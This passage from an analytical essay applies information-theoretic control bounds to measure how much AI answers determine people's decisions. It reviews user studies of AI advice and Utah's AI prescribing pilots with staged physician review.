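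The AI still contributes only 1 bit of selection. It can choose between two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of decisions, and it cannot arrange for one particular customer to withdraw while the rest do not. Each customer's decision carries the same 1 bit about the answer, so an observer learns no more about the answer from a million decisions than from one.

Copying can also make up for weak obedience. Suppose a million people vote on a proposal, and each follows the AI's answer 1% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Each voter then matches the answer 50.5% of the time, which gives the AI only 0.00007 bits of selection over that voter. But if the AI says "yes", the expected number of votes in favor is 505,000, ten standard deviations above half, so the proposal will almost certainly pass. If the AI says "no", the proposal will almost certainly fail. The AI therefore has almost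 a full bit of selection over the result, although its answer reduces the entropy of the votes by only about 71 bits out of a million.

These calculations assume that everyone receives the same answer. If the AI can answer each of the million people separately, it can send a million bits, even if each person hears only "yes" or "no". If they all obey, it can choose any combination of decisions, including one in which a single customer withdraws. A limit of one bit per person is therefore much weaker than a limit of one bit shared by everyone.

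## What entropy reduction leaves out

Lower entropy makes a result more certain, whether or not anyone wants that result. If a million bank customers all obey one answer, the entropy of their decisions falls to almost nothing, but the bank may still run out of cash. Touchette and Lloyd write in their 2004 paper that other measures may suit other purposes. An engineer might want to keep a system close to a target, save energy, or even raise entropy to mix something.

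### A hidden bit

Suppose the 1,000 switches on a panel should all be on or all be off, depending on a hidden bit, B, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each switch starts on or off at random, independently of the others and of B. Only the AI knows B. It answers "on" or "off", and the crew sets every switch accordingly.

Let X record which switches are wrong, but not the value of B. X starts with 1,000 bits of entropy. If the AI always answers "on", the switches are equally likely to end up all correct or all wrong, so 1 bit remains and the reduction is 999 bits. No fixed answer can achieve a larger reduction from any starting distribution, so the open-loop term is 999 bits. If the AI answers with the true value of B, every switch ends up correct and the reduction is 1,000 bits.

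The correct answer carries no information about which switches were wrong at the start, because each switch was equally likely to be right or wrong whatever B was. The information term is therefore zero, so the bound appears to be 999 bits, and the AI appears to have exceeded it by 1 bit.

The calculation goes wrong because B affects both the answer and the result. The theorem assumes that a message has the same effect whether the controller always sends it or chooses it. Here, a fixed "on" makes the switches right half the time, while an "on" from the informed AI always makes them right. The first step of the proof fails because it uses a single response rule for both cases.

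The two papers by Touchette and Lloyd differ on this point. Their 2000 letter states only that the environment is uncorrelated with the system, a condition B meets. In the 2004 paper, the hidden noise is also independent of the controller's message, which rules B out.

We can repair the calculation by adding B to X. The state then starts with 1,001 bits, and either policy removes 1,000 of them, leaving 1 because B is still random. The open-loop term is also 1,000 bits, so the bound holds, but neither the bound nor the entropy reduction favors the correct answer. An AI that always gave the opposite of B would also remove 1,000 bits.

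| AI's answer | Switches right at the end | Reduction without B in X (bits) | Reduction with B in X (bits) | Bound with B in X (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "on" | All or none, with even odds | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The value of B | All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| The opposite of B | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

If X records only the positions of the switches, the uninformed AI looks better than the informed one. Always answering "on" leaves every switch on, which removes all 1,000 bits of entropy. Answering correctly leaves them all on or all off with equal probability, which removes 999 bits.

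### What has to be in the state

The theorem applies only if X includes everything that both correlates with the answer, M, and affects the result. If Z is everything outside X that affects the result, then I(Z;M|X) must be 0, meaning that once X is known, the answer gives no further information about Z.

The weather could be another such variable, like the crew's mood in an earlier example. If an AI reads the forecast before choosing between two repair methods, and rain would ruin one of them, X has to include the weather.

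Leaving a variable out of X can cause an error much larger than the information the AI has about that variable. If X includes the million-bit memory but not its 50-bit password, the open-loop term is less than a billionth of a bit. A controller that knows the password still removes a million bits of entropy, although its message carries no information about the memory. The controller therefore appears to violate the bound by a million bits.

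An observer who uses the theorem to infer what an AI knows can therefore be mistaken. In the hidden-bit example, someone who saw a reduction of 1,000 bits and calculated an open-loop term of 999 would infer that the AI knew something about which switches were wrong, when it knew nothing about them.

Mixing in some random answers can reveal an omitted variable, provided that the crew trusts them as much as the AI's. If, from the same recorded starting state, "on" works better when the AI chose it than when it came from a coin toss, then something outside X is affecting both the answer and the result. If there is no difference, an omitted variable may still exist but have had no effect in the cases tested.

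### Certainty and value

Entropy reduction is only one part of getting what one wants. Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows what the other part is. Suppose a utility function u(x) gives a score to every state of the world. We can turn the scores into a goal distribution, G, that gives more probability to better states, by making G(x) proportional to 2 to the power u(x). If P is the actual distribution of outcomes, then

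expected utility = constant − [H(P) + KL(P‖G)].

To raise expected utility, a controller has to lower the sum of the entropy and the divergence from the goal, so lowering the entropy alone may not help.

Suppose each correctly set switch on the panel is worth 2 points and each incorrectly set one is worth 0. In the goal distribution, each switch is then set correctly with probability 4/5.

| Situation | Expected number of right switches | Entropy of the errors (bits) | Divergence from the goal (bits) | Sum (bits) |
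|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 500 | 1,000 | 322 | 1,322 |
| After a fixed "on" | 500 | 1 | 1,321 | 1,322 |
| After the correct answer | 1,000 | 0 | 322 | 322 |
| After the opposite answer | 0 | 0 | 2,322 | 2,322 |

The fixed answer removes 999 bits of entropy but raises the divergence by 999 bits, and the expected number of correct switches is still 500. The last two rows have the same entropy, so only the divergence distinguishes success from failure.

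A controller can also do well while hardly reducing entropy. In the comments on Wentworth's post, localdeity imagines a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which someone dislikes a randomly chosen quarter. Avoiding all the disliked states raises the chance of a good outcome from 75% to 100%, but if the good states remain equally likely, entropy falls only from 100 bits to 99.58.

Some goals require more entropy. A water company that inspects one of its 32 stations each day may want the choice to be unpredictable, so that no station can prepare. Its goal distribution has 5 bits of entropy, and a schedule that always sends inspectors to the same station fails even though its entropy is zero.

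The limit on continuous control has a similar gap. Leighton and colleagues note that the true goal is usually some measure of performance rather than a whole distribution. For their randomly flipping bit, the formula gives the same minimum information rate whether the goal is to keep the bit at 0 or at 1 for 70% of the time. They also note that the minimum can be negative when the goal is a wider distribution than the system would reach by itself, and they describe a case where the best control needs no information.

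### Why utility cannot simply replace entropy

An obvious remedy is to replace entropy with expected utility in the theorem. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, a call for researchers in the mathematics of agents, lists this as a possible project. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg had already extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to another kind of measure, convex cost functions.

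Directly substituting expected utility for entropy reduction gives a true but useless bound. The open-loop term would be the largest gain in utility that any fixed message could produce from any starting distribution. A sighted policy's gain is an average of the gains for particular combinations of starting state and message, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A blind controller that started in the most favorable state and always sent the best message for it would therefore do at least as well.

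On the panel, the most favorable start is one where every switch is wrong and B is certain to be "on". A fixed answer of "on" gains 1,000 right switches from that start. The informed AI gains 500 on average, because half of its switches were already right. This comparison doesn't show that the AI knew anything.

Entropy behaves differently because a mixture of distributions can have more entropy than any of the distributions in it. A controller that observes the system's state can merge outcomes that would otherwise be spread out, and the information term in the bound accounts for this.

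### Distance from a goal

A 2026 extension of the theorem avoids the favorable start. It compares a policy with one that faces the same starting distribution but lacks the information. It also measures failure by the divergence of the outcomes from a goal distribution, in the opposite order from Wentworth's formula:

L = KL(G‖P(X')).

If the goal is a single outcome, the loss L is −log₂ of the probability of reaching it. The loss is zero if success is certain, 1 bit if success happens half the time, and infinite if failure is certain. X' can be any measurement of the result, such as whether the job succeeded, and need not have the same possible values as X.

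The comparison policy sends each message as often as the AI does, but without regard to X. Write L_blind for its loss. The main inequality is

L_blind − L ≤ I(X;M) + C√L.

C depends on r, the probability of the least likely starting state. A value of 1.25 + 0.59 log₂(1/r) bits is large enough.

The reason for the correction term, C√L, appears when we write out the left side. If P is the distribution of outcomes under the AI's policy and Q is the one under the comparison policy, then

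L_blind − L = Σ G(x') log₂ [P(x')/Q(x')].

If the sum were weighted by P(x') instead of G(x'), it would equal KL(P‖Q), which is at most I(X;M) by the data-processing inequality. Replacing G with P introduces an error, but this error is small when L is small, because the two distributions are then close. The correction term is an upper bound on the error.

The best blind policy has a loss, L*, that is no greater than L_blind. The inequality therefore also gives

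I(X;M) ≥ L* − L − C√L.

This version does not require knowing how often the AI sends each message. If the AI always achieves the goal exactly, L is zero, the correction disappears, and the AI must have at least L* bits of information.

In the hidden-bit example, the goal is to get every switch right. A blind AI does this at most half the time, so L* is 1 bit. The AI that knows B has zero loss, so by the inequality its answer carries at least 1 bit about the state, which must now include B. The AI that always gives the opposite answer has infinite loss, so the loss distinguishes getting every switch right from getting every switch wrong, which the entropy reduction does not.

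For the memory with a 50-bit password, L* is 50 bits. The size of the memory, which dominated the entropy calculation, has no effect.

### The umbrella

Suppose someone has to go outside to complete a task, and there is a 50% chance of rain. They can take an umbrella, leave it at home, or stay in. They succeed only if they go out suitably equipped for the weather. How much must they know about the weather to succeed 99% of the time?

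The original theorem gives no useful bound here. Staying in guarantees failure, so it reduces uncertainty from 1 bit about the weather to 0 bits about the result, and the open-loop term is 1 bit. The person who succeeds 99% of the time leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about success, a reduction of 0.92 bits. The theorem therefore implies that the person has at least −0.08 bits of information, which is true of everyone because information is never negative.

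The extension does better because staying in no longer counts as an achievement. Without information about the weather, the person can succeed at most half the time, so L* is 1 bit. With 99% success, L is 0.0145 bits. Each kind of weather has a probability of 1/2, so C is 1.84 and the correction is 0.22 bits. The information must be at least

1 − 0.0145 − 0.22 = 0.76 bits.

A forecast that is wrong one time in a hundred, whatever the weather, carries 0.92 bits, so the certified amount is correct but somewhat low. The example also shows that the inequality needs a correction, because without one it would require 0.99 bits, more than this forecast carries.

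The inequality in *Do-Divergence* certifies the full 0.92 bits here because it compares the two outcome distributions directly. The extension is somewhat less precise, but it gives a result about loss that holds for any goal distribution.

The correction can make the inequality useless when there are many starting states. If X includes B and all 1,000 switches, C is about 590. For an AI that gets the panel right 99% of the time, the correction is then 71 bits, and the inequality certifies nothing. But the switches' starting positions don't affect whether they end up right, so X can consist of B alone. C is then 1.84 again, and the inequality certifies 0.76 bits. The best choice of X includes every common cause and as little else as possible.

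### Applying it to an answer channel

For an AI that answers questions, L* − L would measure how much its answers improve on the best uninformed answers to the same recipient. When the goal is a single outcome, this is the logarithm of the probability of success with the AI's answers divided by the probability with the best uninformed answers. An improvement of 1 bit means that the AI's answers double the chance of success, however many switches the crew moved.

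The comparison policy may also keep some of the information. If V is the part it keeps, the information term becomes I(X;M|V), and the losses become averages over V. If V holds the facts that people put in their questions, an AI that repeats those facts adds nothing to the information term by doing so.

To calculate L*, however, we need to know the recipient's response rule, including how the recipient would respond to answers the AI never gives. Suppose the AI always states B correctly, and every panel ends up right. If the crew obeys every answer, a blind AI would succeed half the time, and L* is 1 bit. But if the crew has its own gauge and would correct 90% of wrong answers, a blind AI would succeed 95% of the time, and L* is only 0.07 bits. The work records would be identical in both cases, because the crew never received a wrong answer.

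The more a recipient can do alone, the less we can infer about the AI from the inequality. It gives only a minimum for what the AI knows, so the AI in the second case may still know B perfectly, but when L* is low, success is weak evidence that it does.

Once the response rule is known, a simple procedure finds L*. It starts with a blind policy that sends all messages equally often, and then repeatedly updates the probability of each message m:

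new p(m) = p(m) × Σ G(x') P(x'|m) / P(x').

Here P(x'|m) is the distribution of outcomes after a fixed message m, and P(x') is the distribution under the current blind policy. Each update raises the probability of messages that make underrepresented goal outcomes more likely. With N messages, n updates bring the loss to within log₂(N)/n bits of L*, as long as every goal outcome has some message that can produce it. The procedure also works if some messages are forbidden.

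Suppose an AI can tell the crew "east", "west" or "call the inspector". The failed pump is equally likely to be in either hall, and the inspector finds the right hall 98% of the time. A blind policy that starts by choosing each message a third of the time chooses "call the inspector" 49% of the time after one update and 99.8% after ten. The best blind policy always calls the inspector, so L* is 0.03 bits. An AI that names the right hall every time has one bit of information about the pump's location, but its success shows only that it has at least 0.03 bits.

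An AI may also have information about the response rule, separate from what it knows about the current state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions in which all possible rules of change are equally likely beforehand. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward conveys exactly n log m bits about those rules. If their model fitted a recipient with ten possible moods and an AI with two possible answers, the AI's best answers for the ten moods would together convey 10 bits about how the recipient responds. I(X;M) does not count these bits, because both the original theorem and the extension take the response rule as given.

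## Experiments with people who act on AI answers

When an AI is nearly always right, there is little evidence of how people would treat its mistakes. Researchers can get that evidence by deliberately giving people wrong answers, which shows how much an answer determines the recipient's decision, D. Other trials track what happens after the decision and show how much the result depends on who received the answer.

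These researchers counted right answers, finished laboratory tasks or monthly profits, and none of them measured the entropy of a state of the world. Where people had two possible responses and the researchers varied the message at random, we can convert the response rates into an approximate number of bits.

### Right and wrong answers at random

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

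Of the participants, 121 worked alone. The other 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants did not have to open the chat or accept the chatbot's answer.

People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer ready and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures include the almost half of puzzles for which participants never opened the chat.

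To turn these rates into bits, let M be whether the answer the chatbot had ready was right, and let D be whether the participant's final answer was right. We assume that both values of M were equally likely, which is roughly true, and ignore differences between participants and between puzzles. Participants were then right 51% of the time overall, so D has almost exactly 1 bit of entropy. Given M, the entropy of D averages 0.88 bits. The difference, 0.12 bits, is the chatbot's selection over the participants' answers.

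Selection was larger when participants opened the chat. In those cases they followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones. If everyone who rejected a wrong answer went on to find the right one, as the overall solution rates imply nearly everyone did, D carries 0.44 bits about M. This is close to the 0.46 bits for a recipient who follows three answers in four and otherwise tosses a coin.

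The overall figure is only 0.12 bits because the final answers do not show who had opened the chat. If they did, it would be about 0.23 bits, since participants opened the chat for just over half the puzzles.

| Group | Solved after a right answer | Solved after a wrong answer | Selection (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all puzzles | 71.0% | 31.5% | 0.12 |
| First experiment, chat opened | 92.7% | 20.2% | 0.44 |
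| Second experiment, frequent users, no time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% | 0.27 |
| Second experiment, frequent users, 30 seconds per puzzle | 71.3% | 12.1% | 0.28 |

In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, the time limit lowered the solution rate on a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. It also made frequent users, those who opened the chat at least twice, worse at the puzzles whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong, but it hardly changed the chatbot's selection. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

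Participants who opened the chat followed 79.8% of its wrong answers, but many would probably have made the same mistakes without it. People who worked alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, presumably most often by giving the same tempting answer as the chatbot. If the participants who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as those who worked alone, the wrong answers changed the result for only about one in four of them.

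The KL divergence from the results of people working alone supports the same point. Across all puzzles, it is 0.19 bits when the chatbot was right and 0.06 bits when it was wrong. Wrong answers changed the results less because many people already failed when working alone. The chance of failure was 49% with a random mixture of right and wrong answers and 68.5% with wrong answers only. This is an increase by a factor of 1.4, within the limit of 2 for a message with two possible values.

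Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. The model's age matters little here, because the researchers chose its answers in advance. The choice of puzzles matters more, since few everyday questions have a wrong answer that half of all people would give unprompted.

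### An answer in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. It reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant received six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

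In the first experiment, 314 people could respond with "I don't know", and some of them could also ask the chatbot. Participants withheld an answer in 36% of responses without the chatbot and 6% with it. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by saying "I don't know".

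| Condition in the last experiment | Withheld an answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% |

Here the message is the presence or absence of an AI answer, and the participant chooses whether to answer at all. If an AI answer is equally likely to be present or absent, the participant's choice carries 0.17 bits about the message with no money at stake and 0.11 bits with money at stake. These figures measure control over whether people answer, but not over what they answer, because the researchers never compared the wrong answers with right ones.

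The fall in correct answers shows that a message can displace what the recipient already knows, because some participants who would have answered correctly on their own gave the chatbot's wrong answer instead. In the fourth experiment, people who stood to lose money relied on the chatbot slightly less, consulting it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who did not.

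The wrong answers also made people more confident. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it.

These results describe how people behave towards a chatbot that is almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, which would often be sensible. The experiment would have been harder to run with newer models, because GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered the questions correctly, though all three failed the one about the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

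### Advice that people say they followed

Personal advice, unlike film trivia, can have consequences after the experiment ends. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people in the UK. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions.

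People did not become noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following even the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes.

The two headline rates compare a yes-or-no outcome with a control group, and the same arithmetic as before gives 0.02 bits. This is information about which kind of conversation a person had, not which decision the chatbot recommended. To measure selection, researchers would have to randomize the advice. For example, they could recruit people undecided about a job offer and have the chatbot urge half to accept and half to refuse.

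The trial also did not measure what participants would have done without the advice. Someone who already planned to see a doctor when the chatbot recommended it counts as having followed advice. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so they were probably not just carrying out existing plans, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not assign surprising advice at random. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports, which may reflect poor memory or a wish to please the researchers.

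The researchers did randomize what the chatbot knew about each participant. When it had their demographic details and questionnaire answers, the reported rate of following its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. An AI can use such information to steer a decision, as with the manager who does the opposite of what they were inclined to do when told to reconsider, or to recommend what the person was going to do anyway. Either use would raise the reported rate.

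The reasons given for advice also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over time, cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice. A justification is part of the message, so an AI that can send only "yes" or "no" can't give a good one.

### Losses between the answer and the decision

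A right answer can also fail to affect the decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

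| Stage | Cases that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Conversation between model and participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final list | Less than 34.5% |

The first drop came largely from how participants described the cases. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in only seven of those did the participant mention more symptoms later. A model cannot use a symptom that is missing from the conversation, so its answer carries less information about the case. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the same dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

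The second drop came after the model had answered. On average, a conversation mentioned 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking conditions from the conversation at random would have kept the share at 34.0%, so participants recognized the relevant conditions slightly better than chance.

This looks very different from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where people who opened the chat accepted most of what they read. But the puzzle chatbot gave one answer, which participants only had to copy, while the medical chatbots usually offered several possibilities and left the choice to users who could not judge between them.

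The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, but their users did so less than 44.2% of the time.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients consulted the same chatbots and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Because the chatbots were unchanged, the improvement must have come from how the simulated patients asked questions and used the replies. However, the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

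No participant was ill, and the trial ended with the decision, so it provides no evidence about anyone's health. The models date from 2024, and a newer chatbot might avoid part of the first loss by asking about missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether their users would do any better.

### From the decision to the outcome

Even when people act on an answer, the outcome may not change. In the UK trial of personal advice, most participants reported doing what the chatbot had suggested, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

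Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether access to AI models helps novices do physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had the same equipment and no human guidance, so the comparison isolates the effect of access to the models.

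Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4 compared with the internet alone, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The improvement in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is about 0.5, with a range from −0.4 to 1.4. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 in total for someone who came to every session, so the length of the answers clearly did not limit their success.

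The trial does not show where the rest was lost. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so some participants may have failed because they followed those answers. Others may have had a good answer but lacked the manual skill to use it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a procedure looks like. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record which answers each participant followed and how well they carried them out.

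AI did help participants get further. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Repeating the trial with the stronger models of late 2026 could produce a larger effect.

Amplification requires a capable recipient, but 84% of participants in this trial scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Hong and colleagues found no sign that more experienced participants gained more from AI in growing cells, but they could easily have missed such an effect because the range of experience was so narrow.

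A trial in Kenya had a wider range of recipients. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, studied small businesses whose owners could consult an adviser based on GPT-4. According to Columbia Business School, the trial had 640 owners. Half got the adviser through WhatsApp, and the other half got business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers surveyed the owners about their revenues and profits over roughly two and a half months.

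On average, the AI had no detectable effect. But results were nearly 10% worse with AI than without it among owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial, and may have been more than 15% better among those whose businesses had been doing well.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account of the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners tended to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which often reduced their profits. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car wash owner, for instance, began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

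This is supplementation in Ashby's sense. The AI offered a range of suggestions, and the owner completed the selection using knowledge of the business that the AI lacked. The difference in profits seems to have arisen between the AI's answer and the owner's decision.

The gap between the two groups is better established than the gain for the stronger one. The cause of the gap is less certain, because the researchers could not assign earlier success at random. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash or better locations, which could explain part of the gap. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, gave a different explanation. It put the weaker owners' loss at about 8% and attributed it to their seeking help with harder tasks. The trial took place in 2023, and a current model might give fewer generic suggestions.

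To measure amplification by itself, researchers would have to hold the decision fixed as well as the answer. They could ask strong and weak owners to carry out the same suggestion and compare how much each earned from it.

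## Deployed systems whose answers people and institutions carry out

An institution can change the effects of an AI's answers without changing the AI or the list of answers it may give. Utah is doing this in stages through a one-year pilot that a startup called Nolla Health began on October 5, 2026. An AI prescribes acne treatments to adults, and physicians check fewer of its prescriptions as the pilot goes on.

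### A prescription from a fixed list

The acne AI can only select from preapproved treatment pathways, none of which includes an oral drug, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor, so the AI can also answer with a referral. If the list had 15 pathways, the AI would have 16 possible answers, including referral, and each answer would carry at most 4 bits.

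The AI receives far more than 4 bits. Patients fill out a questionnaire and photograph their faces. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes this as a five-angle face scan. The photographs contain millions of bits, but only the information that changes the AI's answer can affect the patient's treatment. The app also calculates an acne severity score. If patients see that score and act on it, for instance by using more of the cream, the score is also part of the message.

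Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. How much information the AI's answers carry about the clinicians' choices depends on how varied those choices are. If clinicians would choose each of the 16 answers equally often, and the AI's disagreements with them were spread evenly over the other 15, its answers would carry 3.6 bits at 96% agreement. But if clinicians would give 96% of patients the same cream, an AI that recommended that cream to everybody would also agree with them 96% of the time, and its answers would carry no information.

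Patients have little say in the choice of treatment but a large effect on the result, since a cream works only if they apply it. They also supply new information later. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, and that the company refers those who are not improving to a clinician.

### The same list under looser review

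*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. ABC News quotes the company's account of them. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology reports slightly different details, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

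The AI can give the same answers in both stages, but the response rule changes. Suppose the physicians in the first stage would approve only one of the 15 treatments for a particular patient, and would send the patient to a clinician if the AI recommended any other. The AI can then choose between two outcomes, the approved treatment and the clinician, so it has 1 bit of selection. In the second stage, the patient receives whatever the AI picks, so the AI has the full 4 bits.

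A second calculation shows what this could mean for patients. Suppose the AI recommends the wrong treatment to 400 patients in every 10,000, and each physician who reviews a case has a three-in-four chance of noticing the mistake, independently of the other physicians. The figures for the third stage don't include the extra reviews for side effects and escalations.

| Stage | Wrong prescriptions issued per 10,000 patients | Mistakes that no physician notices |
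|---|---|---|
| Two physicians approve each case first | 25 | 25 |
| One physician reviews each case afterwards | 400 | 100 |
| One physician reviews a 10% sample | 400 | 370 |

The error rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The entire increase in wrong prescriptions issued comes from moving the review from before the prescription to after it. Reviewing only a sample then lets more of those mistakes continue. Physicians' reviews may also be less independent of the AI than the calculation assumes, because the physicians have seen its answer. Shaw and Nave's results with puzzles suggest that this matters, although their participants were not experts judging cases in their own field.

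The pilot advances to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. With so few patients, the absence of serious events is weak evidence about rare harm. If 3% of patients would suffer a serious event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. Among 500 patients, the chance would be about the same if the rate were 0.6%. Topical acne drugs presumably cause serious events much less often than either rate, but the evidence for that comes from earlier experience with the drugs, not from the pilot.

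The list itself gives some protection at every stage, since each answer on it leads to a topical treatment or a doctor.

### Who can refuse a prescription

In the first stage, either physician can stop a prescription. Later, the patient can still decline to use it, and the state can refuse to let the pilot advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also gives Nolla Health a reason to be careful, because it bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement lasts 12 months. It covers only the services in the company's proposal, so Nolla Health cannot add new kinds of treatment without the state's written consent.

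Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws for a pilot but not federal ones. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. If it is, the agency could block answers that Utah has agreed to carry out.

The state receives monthly reports on how many patients the company has treated and what outcomes it has observed. The reports cannot show what would have happened to these patients without the app. Some would have waited for a dermatologist, some would have bought a cream without a prescription, and some would have got better without treatment. The state could find out by randomly assigning half of the applicants to get access at once and the other half three months later, then comparing the two groups' skin just before the second group starts.

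### Renewing what a doctor already chose

Utah's older pilot gives its AI an even smaller choice. The startup Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that 190 drugs are eligible, and that a human doctor must have issued the first prescription. That doctor has already supplied the bits needed to pick one drug from the list, up to 7.6. The AI can decline or renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, so even if it sets the length itself, it supplements the doctor's selection, in Ashby's terms, with at most 2 bits.

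A renewal is easy to get right when nothing has changed since the doctor's visit, so the AI mainly needs information about what has changed, such as a new diagnosis or a second drug that interacts with the first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends a "soft requirement", rather than a strict one, that such decisions draw on the patient's electronic health record. With access to the record, the AI could give an answer of the same length that depends on facts the patient forgot to mention. Many of the conversations that Bean and colleagues studied went wrong because of such omissions.

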